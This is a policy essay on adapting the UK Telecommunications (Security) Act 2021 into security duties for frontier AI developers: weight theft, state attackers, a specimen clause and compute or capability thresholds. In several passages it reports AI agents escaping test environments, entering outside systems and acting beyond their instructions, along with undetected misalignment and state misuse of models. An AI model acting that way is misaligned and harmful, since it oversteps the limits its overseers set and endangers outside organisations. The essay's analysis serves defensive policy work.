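# The UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as a Model for Security Duties on AI Developers

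## Where the Act came from and why it is considered for AI

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is a United Kingdom law that requires the companies running public phone and broadband networks to protect them against attack and failure. The communications regulator, Ofcom, checks that they do, and ministers can restrict or ban the use of equipment from suppliers they regard as a danger to national security. The debate over suppliers centred on the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The Act amends the Communications Act 2003, and its main provisions are sections 105A to 105Z29 of that law.

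The Act is relevant to AI because of the problem ministers were trying to solve. Private companies owned networks that hostile governments wanted to get into, and they spent less on protecting them than the country needed. The few firms that train the most capable AI models may now be in a similar position. Anyone drafting a security law for them can study the Act's text and several years of practice under it.

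### Why operators spent too little on security

The government announced a review of the telecoms supply chain in October 2018, when it wanted operators to build fifth-generation mobile (5G) and full fibre broadband quickly. The new networks were harder to defend. The *Telecommunications (Security) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2021), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), explain that this is because 5G runs as software on ordinary commercial hardware and some sensitive "core" functions, such as checking who a user is, would move towards the edge of the network. Other critical industries would also depend on 5G more than they had on earlier generations.

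The first of the review's three questions was how to give operators an incentive to improve their security, according to the trade body techUK's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review report published*. DCMS gave its answer in July 2019 in the *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (the Review). Officials named two main concerns, which Mondaq's *Government sets out plans for stronger cyber security controls* quotes. One was poor security practice across the industry, "driven by a lack of incentives to manage security risks to an appropriate level". The other was national dependence on very few suppliers, which the trade magazine Professional Security listed as Huawei (then the UK market leader), Ericsson and Nokia. Jeremy Wright, then Secretary of State, told the Commons that the industry's existing protections were unlikely to be adequate (UK Parliament, *Government statement on telecoms supply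 chain review*, 2019).

Operators have a "lack of incentives" to improve security because they pay the whole cost but win little business from it, since few customers can tell a well-defended network from a badly defended one. When a network fails or a spy gets in, much of the loss falls on callers, firms that rely on the connection and the state. An operator that budgets sensibly for its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the country would like.

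Since 2011 the Communications Act had required telecoms companies to take measures to protect the security and resilience of their networks, and Ofcom could enforce this duty. The duty had been law for about eight years when officials judged the industry's practices inadequate, and DCMS counted its failure to drive improvement among the reasons for the weak incentives. The government then proposed to add detail about what good security consists of, inspection powers strong enough to find out whether companies had achieved it, and much larger fines. This history counts against the simplest kind of AI law, a single sentence telling developers to keep their models secure.

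### Huawei and the passage of the Act

Better security practices at the operators would not protect against a supplier that was itself the risk. The government called such suppliers "high risk vendors", and on 28 January 2020 it announced that operators were to keep these vendors' equipment out of security-critical functions and sensitive locations, and to use it for no more than 35% of the rest of a 5G or full fibre network.

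That position lasted less than six months. On 15 May the US Department of Commerce changed its export rules so that Huawei could no longer use American technology or software to produce essential components. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, reassessed the company and concluded that it could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei 5G equipment affected by the change. On 14 July ministers announced that operators should stop buying the affected equipment after the end of 2020 and remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. DCMS attributes the decision to the change in American trade rules and the resulting uncertainty about Huawei's supply chain, and its account does not cite any discovery about Huawei's conduct.

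Ministers could announce all this but not require it, because the NCSC only gave advice and no law allowed the government to impose binding controls on an operator's choice of supplier. The bill closed that gap and the one the Review had found. It became law on 17 November 2021, and its main duties came into force on 1 October 2022.

Detailed guidance followed on 1 December 2022. The first measures were due in spring 2024 and the last, on the original timetable, in April 2028 (Ofcom, 2025), almost nine years after the Review. That pace is defensible for networks that companies build and replace over a decade. But AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so under a copy of the telecoms schedule, their systems would change many times before the final measures applied.

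### The framework and who runs it

The Act binds public telecoms providers, meaning companies that provide a public electronic communications network or service. Its central term is "security compromise", an event that harms a network, a service or the data connected with it. Parliament and ministers built a four-part framework around these definitions.

| Part | Who makes it | What it contains | If a provider falls short |
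| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The broad duty | Parliament, in the Act itself | Providers must take appropriate and proportionate measures against security compromises, and must limit the damage when one occurs | The provider breaks the law and Ofcom can fine it |
| The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 ("the Regulations") | The Secretary of State | Specific measures that providers must take | The provider breaks the law and Ofcom can fine it |
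| The Telecommunications Security Code of Practice ("the Code") | The Secretary of State | Detailed technical guidance, which applies differently to companies of different sizes | No breach from that alone, but Ofcom and the courts must take the Code into account |
| Powers against suppliers | The Secretary of State | A designation notice names a supplier; a designated vendor direction orders providers to limit, stop or remove their use of its products | The Secretary of State can penalise the provider |

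Parliament provided that nothing in the Regulations affects the broad duty, so a company that has taken every listed measure can still be in breach if its own risks called for more. The Code is less strict. Ofcom can make a provider that seems to be departing from it explain why, and a good explanation may be enough. Although the Code is guidance, ministers must consult on a draft and lay it before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to block it. They used their power to revise the Code after operators had some experience with it. In June 2026, the government responded to feedback on its proposed changes (Jackson, 2026, *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*).

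Designated vendor directions concern suppliers such as Huawei, but they impose duties only on the operators that bought the suppliers' equipment.

Three bodies administer the Act. The Secretary of State, the senior minister in charge of the relevant department, writes the Regulations and the Code. The minister can also designate suppliers, but only in the interests of national security, and enforces the directions that follow.

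Ofcom is an independent public corporation that also regulates broadcasting and post. It must seek to ensure that providers comply with their security duties. It can assess a company at the company's expense, test its defences, and fine it up to 10% of turnover. It must also tell the Secretary of State about any compromise that could seriously threaten national security. Ofcom reported that in the first two years it actively monitored the 40 largest providers, which account for the vast majority of the sector's revenue. It has a smaller role when the problem is a supplier. Ministers can ask it to collect information on whether operators are obeying a direction, but ministers decide how to respond.

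The NCSC provides the technical expertise. Its threat analysis shaped the security outcomes the government wanted, its guidance is the basis for the Code, and its changed advice led to the July 2020 decision on Huawei. Ofcom and the Secretary of State enforce the Act. One attraction of this split is that a company can discuss its weaknesses with the NCSC without talking to the body that might fine it, although Ofcom and the NCSC do confer about the Code.

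The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, is the closest AI equivalent of the NCSC. Its staff test what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. That work differs from advising a company on how to keep an intelligence service out of its computers, and an AI regime would probably need both kinds of expertise.

### What there is to protect

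Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They most need to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training can cost enormous sums, but anyone who copies the weight files can run the model.

Theft of a model's weights can defeat the developer's protections against misuse, as well as losing it its investment. Many of those protections run on the developer's own servers, where it can see who is using the system, filter requests, and close the account of someone who is trying to build a weapon. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids all of them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

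A telecoms operator that finds an intruder can evict them and repair the network, which is why the Act has a duty to remedy harm as well as a duty to prevent it. An AI developer cannot get stolen model weights back and can remedy very little after the theft, so nearly all the value of a security duty on the developer has to come from prevention.

Someone who stole an AI model could gain a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reports that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 government code repositories. The statement does not say how serious the flaws were, so the figure is better evidence of how many flaws these tools can find than of how dangerous they could be. But a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an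 attacker, and if the attacker had a private copy, the developer could not enforce its terms of use by cutting off access.

The thieves of most concern are states. A state threat here means espionage, theft, sabotage or interference carried out by or for a foreign government. When the Act was before Parliament, DCMS noted that since 2017 the UK had attributed malicious cyber activity to Russia and China and to North Korean and Iranian actors. In *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, Martin (2026) reported that a House of Lords committee in November 2026 called the country "underprepared" for risks that include cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran. Both sources are good evidence that these governments attack British targets, but they concern national infrastructure and public services, so they are only indirect evidence about attempts to steal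 model weights.

It is less clear that AI developers spend too little on security, as telecoms operators did. The model weights are a developer's main product, so it has a stronger commercial reason to guard them than an operator had to harden its network. But that reason covers only the developer's own losses. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to break into hospitals in another country, the hospitals would bear the damage, and a developer that budgeted only for its own losses would not account for it. The case for a legal duty rests on this harm to others.

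### UK law and the ministers responsible in 2026

No UK statute in force puts comparable security duties on AI developers. Data protection law requires companies to secure the personal data they hold, but it covers model weights only incidentally. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, but puts no security duty on their owner. The closest candidate is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would reform the UK's cross-sector cyber rules. The Commons was still considering Lords amendments to it on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The AI measures that the government has proposed adding would need secondary legislation and consultation afterwards, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

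Ministers have given mixed signals about going further. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that in early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. Reynolds was discussing testing, but a security duty would face the same objection.

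There also appears to be no published proposal that works through how the telecoms model would apply to AI developers, so judgements about which of the Act's mechanisms would transfer are only inferences from its text and its record in telecoms.

Responsibility for telecoms and AI policy has also moved within government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held both until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it. The official fact sheet, Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), puts telecoms in an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose Secretary of State is Lisa Nandy. It does not mention telecoms security separately, but the security powers almost certainly went with the rest of telecoms policy. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, explains that Nandy's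 department now has sole oversight of Ofcom. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, where Narayan is based. Reynolds's business department is responsible for AI adoption and frontier technologies. Ball worries that Burnham may have divided AI policy so widely that nobody can control it.

For telecoms, the move needed no change to the Act, because the Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", which in UK law means any minister with that title. The same wording would cause a difficulty in an AI law, because Narayan attends Cabinet but is a Minister of State, one rank below a Secretary of State, and so could not hold the powers personally. Either the powers would go to a Secretary of State whose department does not lead on AI strategy, or the law would have to name a Cabinet Office minister.

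## Defining the harm and writing the duty

A security law for AI developers has to set out which events the companies must guard against and how hard they must try. For telecoms companies, section 105A sets out both. An AI law could keep that section's structure but would need to rewrite much of its central definition.

### The general duty

The UK Parliament gave providers one broad duty to identify the risks of a security compromise, reduce those risks, and prepare for a compromise that happens anyway. The Act's Explanatory Notes give examples of each. A provider can identify risks through a risk assessment and reduce them through design choices such as separating the most sensitive controls from the rest of the network. It can prepare for a compromise by keeping copies of the information that critical functions need and by watching for abnormal activity.

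The measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", but sections 105A to 105D define neither word. In ordinary legal use, a measure is appropriate if it suits its purpose and proportionate if its cost and disruption are reasonable for the risk. A company that takes such measures has therefore complied even if it suffers a break-in, and one that fails to take them is in breach before anyone attacks it. The second consequence is worth copying for AI developers, because a regulator that could act only after model weights were stolen could do little to protect them.

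### What counts as a security compromise

The definition has seven limbs, (a) to (g). Limb (a) covers anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of the network or service. It applies even without an attacker, so a botched software update can qualify. Limb (b) covers unauthorised access, interference and exploitation, and anything that enables them, such as a badly protected password. The Explanatory Notes give "exploitation" a wide meaning that includes using a network's ordinary functions for unauthorised purposes such as espionage.

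Limbs (c) and (d) protect signals, meaning the calls, messages and data that a network carries. A loss of confidentiality is a compromise under (c), and the loss or unauthorised alteration of signals is a compromise under (d). Limbs (e) and (f) give similar protection to electronically stored data, if the event occurs in connection with the network or service. Limb (g) covers knock-on effects only where one provider's problem causes a security compromise at another telecoms network or service.

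Parliament then excluded lawful surveillance from the definition. Otherwise, an operator that intercepted a call under a warrant would be causing the loss of confidentiality it has a duty to prevent. The exception covers conduct that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and several other laws require or authorise, and help a provider gives the police. It also covers conduct under any other enactment, past or future, so far as that enactment serves national security or the prevention of crime.

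An AI law would need some exception of this kind, or British officials testing a model under statutory powers could count as intruders. But "enactment" ordinarily means UK legislation. If a drafter copied the exception, handing over model weights on a foreign government's order would still be a security compromise, even if the order was lawful in that country. That is the right result for an order from a hostile state, but an American developer that received an American order would face a conflict between UK and American law. The drafter should decide deliberately how to treat that case.

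### Responding to a compromise, and the power to add detail

Once a compromise has happened, section 105C further requires the provider to take appropriate and proportionate measures to prevent adverse effects, including effects beyond its own network. The provider must also remedy or mitigate any adverse effect on the network or service itself.

The duty to prevent wider effects suits AI developers much better than the duty to repair. A thief who copies weights may do no damage to the developer's own service, and in that case the duty to repair would never apply. The duty to prevent wider effects would apply at once, and could require the developer to warn organisations the thief was likely to attack or help them fix software flaws that the stolen model could find. An AI version of the Act should extend the repair duty to harm suffered by others.

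Section 105B allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying measures to be taken before a compromise, and section 105D does the same for measures to be taken after one. The minister may specify only measures he or she considers appropriate and proportionate for the relevant statutory purpose. Under section 105D, the minister can specify different measures for different kinds of compromise. That would be useful for AI, since regulations could prescribe what a developer must do on discovering that someone has copied its weights and require much less after a minor intrusion.

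### What the Regulations require

Ministers used these powers to make *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* (2022). Thirteen of the sixteen regulations impose measures, and most of those thirteen use the phrase "appropriate and proportionate". Very small companies, which company law calls micro-entities, are exempt.

Several of the measures concern people. Providers must limit how many people hold powerful permissions and how far those permissions go. A second person must approve significant changes to critical functions. Regulation 10(4) requires providers to identify and reduce the risks from unauthorised conduct by people involved in running the network. A person or committee at board level must supervise the security policy.

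Providers must also design networks so that a compromise in one part does not spread, record who gains access to critical functions, and require suppliers by contract to disclose and reduce risks. They must run tests that imitate real attacks, as far as possible without warning the staff who would have to respond. Network providers must be able to operate, if necessary, without people, equipment or stored data outside the UK.

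A few rules are absolute. No one may hold or use a security permission while in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and providers may not store certain monitoring tools in those countries. The rule on permissions depends on a person's location, regardless of nationality, and an AI law could adopt it almost unchanged.

Regulation 11 shows how the measures fit together. At least once every 12 months, a provider must produce a written assessment of the overall risk of security compromises over the next 12 months. The assessment must take account of the risks the provider found in its network design, suppliers and staff, and of its test results. The Regulations call the result the "assessed security risk", and it helps to determine how often the provider replaces its backup copies, how fast it must deal with a compromise and how soon it installs updates. A provider that understates its risk therefore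 loosens several of its other duties, so a regulator has to judge the assessment's quality as well as check that it exists.

A frontier AI developer could train and release several models between yearly assessments, so an AI version of the duty should also require a new assessment at set events, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a new model outside the team that built it.

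One telecoms measure could do harm if applied to AI developers. Regulation 9 requires providers to keep copies of the information a network needs to operate normally, including an offline copy where proportionate. These copies help a network recover, but every extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. A developer should therefore keep as few as it can without risking the loss of the model.

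### Rewriting the definition for AI

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in UK oversight of AI, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. For security, the telecoms definition partly meets this need.

| Limb of section 105A(2) | Use in a law for AI developers |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Availability, performance and functionality | Mostly drop; an interrupted AI service is a different problem from a stolen model |
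| (b) Unauthorised access, interference and exploitation | Keep access and interference; leave out or narrow exploitation |
| (c) Confidentiality of signals | Drop |
| (d) Loss or alteration of signals | Drop |
| (e) Confidentiality of stored data | Keep, with separate words for weights and for training methods |
| (f) Loss or alteration of stored data | Rewrite to cover tampering during training |
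| (g) Knock-on compromises at other telecoms companies | Replace with harm that a model causes on anyone's systems |

Unauthorised access deserves its own limb in the definition of harm, even when nobody copies anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took weights or customer data, but people had used a powerful model without permission, and for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

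"Exploitation" is harder to carry over to AI. Under the Explanatory Notes' interpretation, it would cover every case in which a customer tricked a released chatbot into helping with something the developer forbids. Preventing such misuse is important, but it depends on how models respond to requests, and including it would turn a security law into a general law on the use of AI.

Copying a model's weights would probably fall within limb (e), since weights are data that the developer stores electronically. Weights still need separate wording because limb (e) applies only to events connected with a network or service, and a developer may hold a newly trained model that it has not yet offered to anyone. Ministers would also need a separate category to attach stricter measures to the loss of weights than to the loss of, say, a customer list.

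A rival who learns a developer's training methods may be able to build a similar model without stealing any weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, mentions a reported 2023 intrusion in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The existing limb would cover messages like those, but not methods that someone learned by listening to a conversation.

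Tampering during training needs new wording because limb (f) protects only data that somebody already holds. Developers collect much of their training material from public sources. An attacker who plants misleading material there for a developer to collect later has altered nothing the developer holds, but the finished model may behave differently as a result.

The largest difference from telecoms is that an AI model can itself act in harmful ways. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". Limb (g) covers harm outside the provider only when it occurs at another telecoms company, so it would not cover an AI agent that entered a hospital's computers.

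The case for covering this last harm in the same law is stronger than the case for leaving it to a separate one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a model an adversary has tampered with may behave much like one that learned bad behaviour in training with no adversary involved, and that many of the same tools detect and limit both. If the law covered only tampering, a developer would have to find the cause of the behaviour before it knew whether the duty applied. The main reason for a separate law is that specialists in keeping intruders out may know little about why a model misbehaves.

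### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration. "Covered model" stands for whatever test decides which models and companies the law reaches.

> **Duty to protect covered models**
>
> (1) A frontier AI developer must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risks of a model compromise, and to prepare for one.
>
> (2) A "model compromise" is any of the following, or anything that enables it, whether or not it is intentional or stops a service:
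>
> (a) unauthorised access to a covered model, or to a system the developer uses to train, store or run it;
>
> (b) the copying or removal of all or part of a covered model's weights without the developer's permission;
>
> (c) the unauthorised disclosure, in any form including speech, of confidential information that would materially help another person to build a similar model;
>
> (d) unauthorised interference with a covered model, or with the data, code or equipment used to train it, including interference with data before the developer collects it;
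>
> (e) a covered model bypassing a restriction on its access, or entering another person's system without consent, when no person instructed it to do so.
>
> (3) In deciding what is proportionate, the developer must take into account harm to people other than itself and its customers, and whether anyone could reverse that harm.

Limbs (b) and (c) depend on the developer's permission, so the clause does not stop a developer from publishing its own weights. The Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap, and such release raises questions about research and competition that a security duty cannot settle.

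### Three test cases

Suppose first that an intruder copies a model's weights and customers notice nothing. Limb (b) applies because it depends only on the copying. It also applies if the intruder gets only part of the file or if the developer has never released the model. The developer is in breach only if its measures were inadequate, and the regulator could have acted on the same shortcomings before the theft.

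The second case is a leak by an insider, and a recent prosecution shows why the wording on speech is there. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an OpenAI engineer installed a recorder, which staff found in September behind a television in an executive conference room where people often discussed confidential technical plans. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he is presumed innocent, that prosecutors allege no direction by a foreign government, and that OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

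A telecoms-style definition would probably miss conduct like this, because a conversation is neither a signal on a network nor stored data. Limb (c) covers such conduct. The words "anything that enables it" are also needed, because nobody has said publicly what, if anything, the device captured.

Those words have the drawback of classing many near misses as compromises. The government faced a similar objection over the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. According to an amendment paper for the bill, one amendment tabled in the House of Lords would have limited an "incident" to events likely to have an adverse effect, instead of events capable of having one. For AI developers, the wider wording seems right in the duty to prevent harm. A narrower test could then apply to the duty to report, where the wider wording would do more damage by producing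 a flood of trivial notices.

In the third case, a model leaves its developer's test environment and enters an outside organisation's computers. The Commons committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Limb (e) covers this even if nobody outside the company tampered with the model. It also applies if a tester told the model to attack a simulated target and it attacked a real one, because nobody instructed the attack on the real target.

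The phrase "no person instructed" is the weak point. It excludes crimes that a customer directs, but many users give an AI agent a goal and let it choose the method. A court would have to decide whether an instruction to finish a job by any available means covered a break-in along the way.

The duty would also be hard to meet. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its audit before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It is unreasonable to require a developer to predict every such act, but a duty to reduce risks can support a reasonable requirement for barriers that still work when prediction fails.

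### Evidence that states target AI developers

How much security is proportionate depends partly on who is likely to attack. The best official evidence is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of leading American models since at least late 2024 by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies believe the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

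Finding that someone knew about conduct is weaker than finding that they directed it, and distillation does not involve copying weights. The specimen clause would cover only part of this conduct. Limb (a) covers companies that used intermediaries to get round a developer's ban on users in their country, but not a permitted customer who breaks the terms of use by training a rival model on the answers. Those terms protect the developer's commercial position as well as the public, so Parliament should be slow to enforce them through a security law. If ministers wanted to stop specific dangerous abilities from spreading in this way, they could add a limb limited to those abilities.

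A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 provides more direct evidence of state involvement. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, the company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in operations against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group deceived Anthropic to use its model against others, which is good evidence that states value these systems but weaker evidence that they are trying to steal them.

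Other sources help to show whether a theft would succeed. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies' defences could stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that the research institute RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. However, Anthropic's own August risk report described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

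RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that around 75% were linked to states. This makes it hard to argue that states would overlook AI developers, although the figure does not cover them.

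There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state copying a leading model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying leaves the original file in place and an intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Whose losses count as proportionate

A hypothetical example shows why subsection (3) of the specimen clause matters. Suppose a security measure costs a developer £40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer £1 billion, the measure saves it an average of £20 million a year, so it has a financial reason to refuse the measure. Now suppose the theft would also cause £9 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and other outsiders. Counting everyone's losses, the measure saves an average of £200 million a year, five times its cost. Section 105A does not specify whose losses a provider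 must weigh, and a company that counted only its own could call the refusal proportionate.

The gap is wider because a developer cannot get stolen weights back. If a regulator judged proportionality too leniently, it could correct the mistake only for later models. A stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, which limits the loss somewhat. But a capable model could do a great deal of damage before then, and nobody can estimate well how much.

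Conversely, if a drafter lets developers and regulators assume that a theft could be catastrophic, almost any measure becomes proportionate, however expensive, including not training the model at all. The word "proportionate" would then set no limit, and companies could not tell what the law required.

The practice of other companies would be a poor limit on the duty here. Anthropic's August report said that no leading developer could yet meet the standard needed against the most capable attackers. If "proportionate" meant what comparable companies do, they could all fall short and still comply. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories spend too little on cyber security for the risks they describe, and that governments should require more. Her comparison suggests that a regulator could better start from a developer's own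 published account of how dangerous its models are, and ask the developer to justify any security budget that seemed too small for that danger.

Ministers could make the test firmer by specifying in regulations what kind of attacker a developer must be able to withstand, perhaps using RAND's five-step scale. The telecoms Regulations contain no such benchmark.

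## Deciding which companies are bound

The specimen clause does not define "covered model", and the definition determines which companies have to pay for better security. Parliament had an easier task in telecoms because public telecoms providers were already a defined class of company, and it put the duty on all of them.

### Tiers in telecoms

A provider's size matters mainly under the Code, which sorts providers into three tiers by turnover. Ofcom (2026) counted the companies that were in the top two tiers on 30 September 2025.

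| Tier | Yearly relevant turnover | Providers | What applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £1 billion or more | 7 | The Act, the Regulations and the Code |
| 2 | £50 million to £1 billion | 31 | The same, with more time for some Code measures |
| 3 | Below £50 million | No count given | The Act and the Regulations; following the Code is optional |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) explains that "relevant turnover" means income from telecoms activity carried out at least partly in the UK. Ofcom therefore excludes grocery sales when it assesses the size of a supermarket's mobile phone business.

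Ofcom reassesses the tiers every year, but a provider changes tier only when its turnover has met the new tier's threshold for two years running. One unusually good year therefore does not bring a small company under the Code. In the year to September 2025, three providers rose from Tier 3 to Tier 2, and one fell back to Tier 3.

The rule works badly for companies that grow. The Code sets a calendar date for each measure, and a provider has to meet the same dates as the rest of its tier, however recently it joined. The tiers are also based on old turnover figures, with those for 2020 used for the 2022/23 reporting cycle. A provider that first exceeded £50 million in 2024 and stayed above it in 2025 would normally join Tier 2 in the 2027/28 cycle, after the dates for most measures had passed. Ofcom deals with this by spreading its questions to new entrants over several years, which is sensible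 but has no basis in the Code's timetable.

An AI law should count its deadlines from the day a company comes within scope. It should also drop the two-year wait, since AI models change quickly.

The Act puts security duties on telecoms providers but not on their suppliers, and Ofcom has found that some providers oversee their suppliers poorly. Cloud companies asked the government who the Code's guidance on outside administrators covered. In response, the UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) proposes a wider definition, "external partners" with privileged access to a telecoms provider's systems, and a new section of guidance on cloud providers. That section is still addressed to the telecoms companies that use the cloud.

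### A duty on every developer

An AI law modelled most closely on the Act would bind everyone who develops an AI model but require only proportionate measures, so small firms would have less to do. Jersey took this approach in its telecoms security law. The Government of Jersey confirmed that the basic duties apply to small companies and new entrants, after some respondents pointed out that small providers might serve critical infrastructure or the government. California may do the same for AI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state review recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, though the legislature has yet to act.

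Binding every AI developer seems too broad for security against states. Few companies can run a phone network, but a student can train a small AI model on a rented computer. Ofcom routinely monitors 38 companies under the Code, and a new AI regulator would probably manage fewer. Thousands of harmless firms would have to pay for legal advice, and nobody would check whether they complied. The law therefore needs a test that identifies the dangerous models.

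California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, offers a good way to compare the candidates. It requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's thresholds every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will bind it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

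### Turnover

Turnover is simple and easy to verify because accountants already measure it and auditors check it. In telecoms it is also a fair guide to potential harm, since a company with more revenue usually has more people depending on its network.

The link between revenue and risk is much weaker in AI. A developer can hold a dangerous model for months before it sells anything, and a thief gains as much from the weights whether or not the owner has customers. California uses revenue only to decide who has the heavier duties. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding obligations fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold was $100 million in an earlier version of the bill, and the California Assembly's analysis lists the increase among several changes made to answer opponents.

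### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model. Lawmakers like it because it has tended to rise with capability and a developer has to plan it in advance.

The two best-known laws set different thresholds. SB 53 covers a "frontier developer", which is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much. The EU figure is a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. A provider above it must, among other things, keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

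*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, casts doubt on the higher figure. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not be "frontier models" under California's definition. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because a single larger model is enough, but a duty that applies to each frontier model would not cover the smaller ones.

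People disagree about how far the statement undermines compute tests. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov also guessed that new methods had roughly tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve. If so, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to match a model that once took 3×10^26, and so just avoid California's threshold. The estimate may be wrong, but there is little doubt that methods are improving, so any fixed threshold will let more dangerous models through each year.

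The exchange also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify training compute. Nesov had earlier estimated that one family of Claude models took about 3×10^26 operations to train, and lowered the figure after Anthropic's statement. A regulator would need the power to inspect a developer's training records.

### Measured capability

A capability test asks directly whether a model can do something dangerous. It would catch an efficient developer that no compute threshold reaches.

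A general measure is hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample: three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The index also has problems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer.

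This objection matters less to a drafter than it seems. A law can list particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help, and apply a test of whether a model has them. It does not have to specify how much better one model is than another. People will argue about borderline results, as they do with most legal tests.

Timing is the worse problem, because testers can only examine a model that already exists, and by then its weights are on the developer's computers. A company that waited for the results before improving its security would be too late, so a capability test also needs a criterion that developers can apply before training.

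### Possession of the weights

The fourth candidate would put the duty on whoever holds the weights of a dangerous model, including a cloud host whose data centres store and run the model for its developer. An intelligence service might attack the host if it found the developer's offices well defended.

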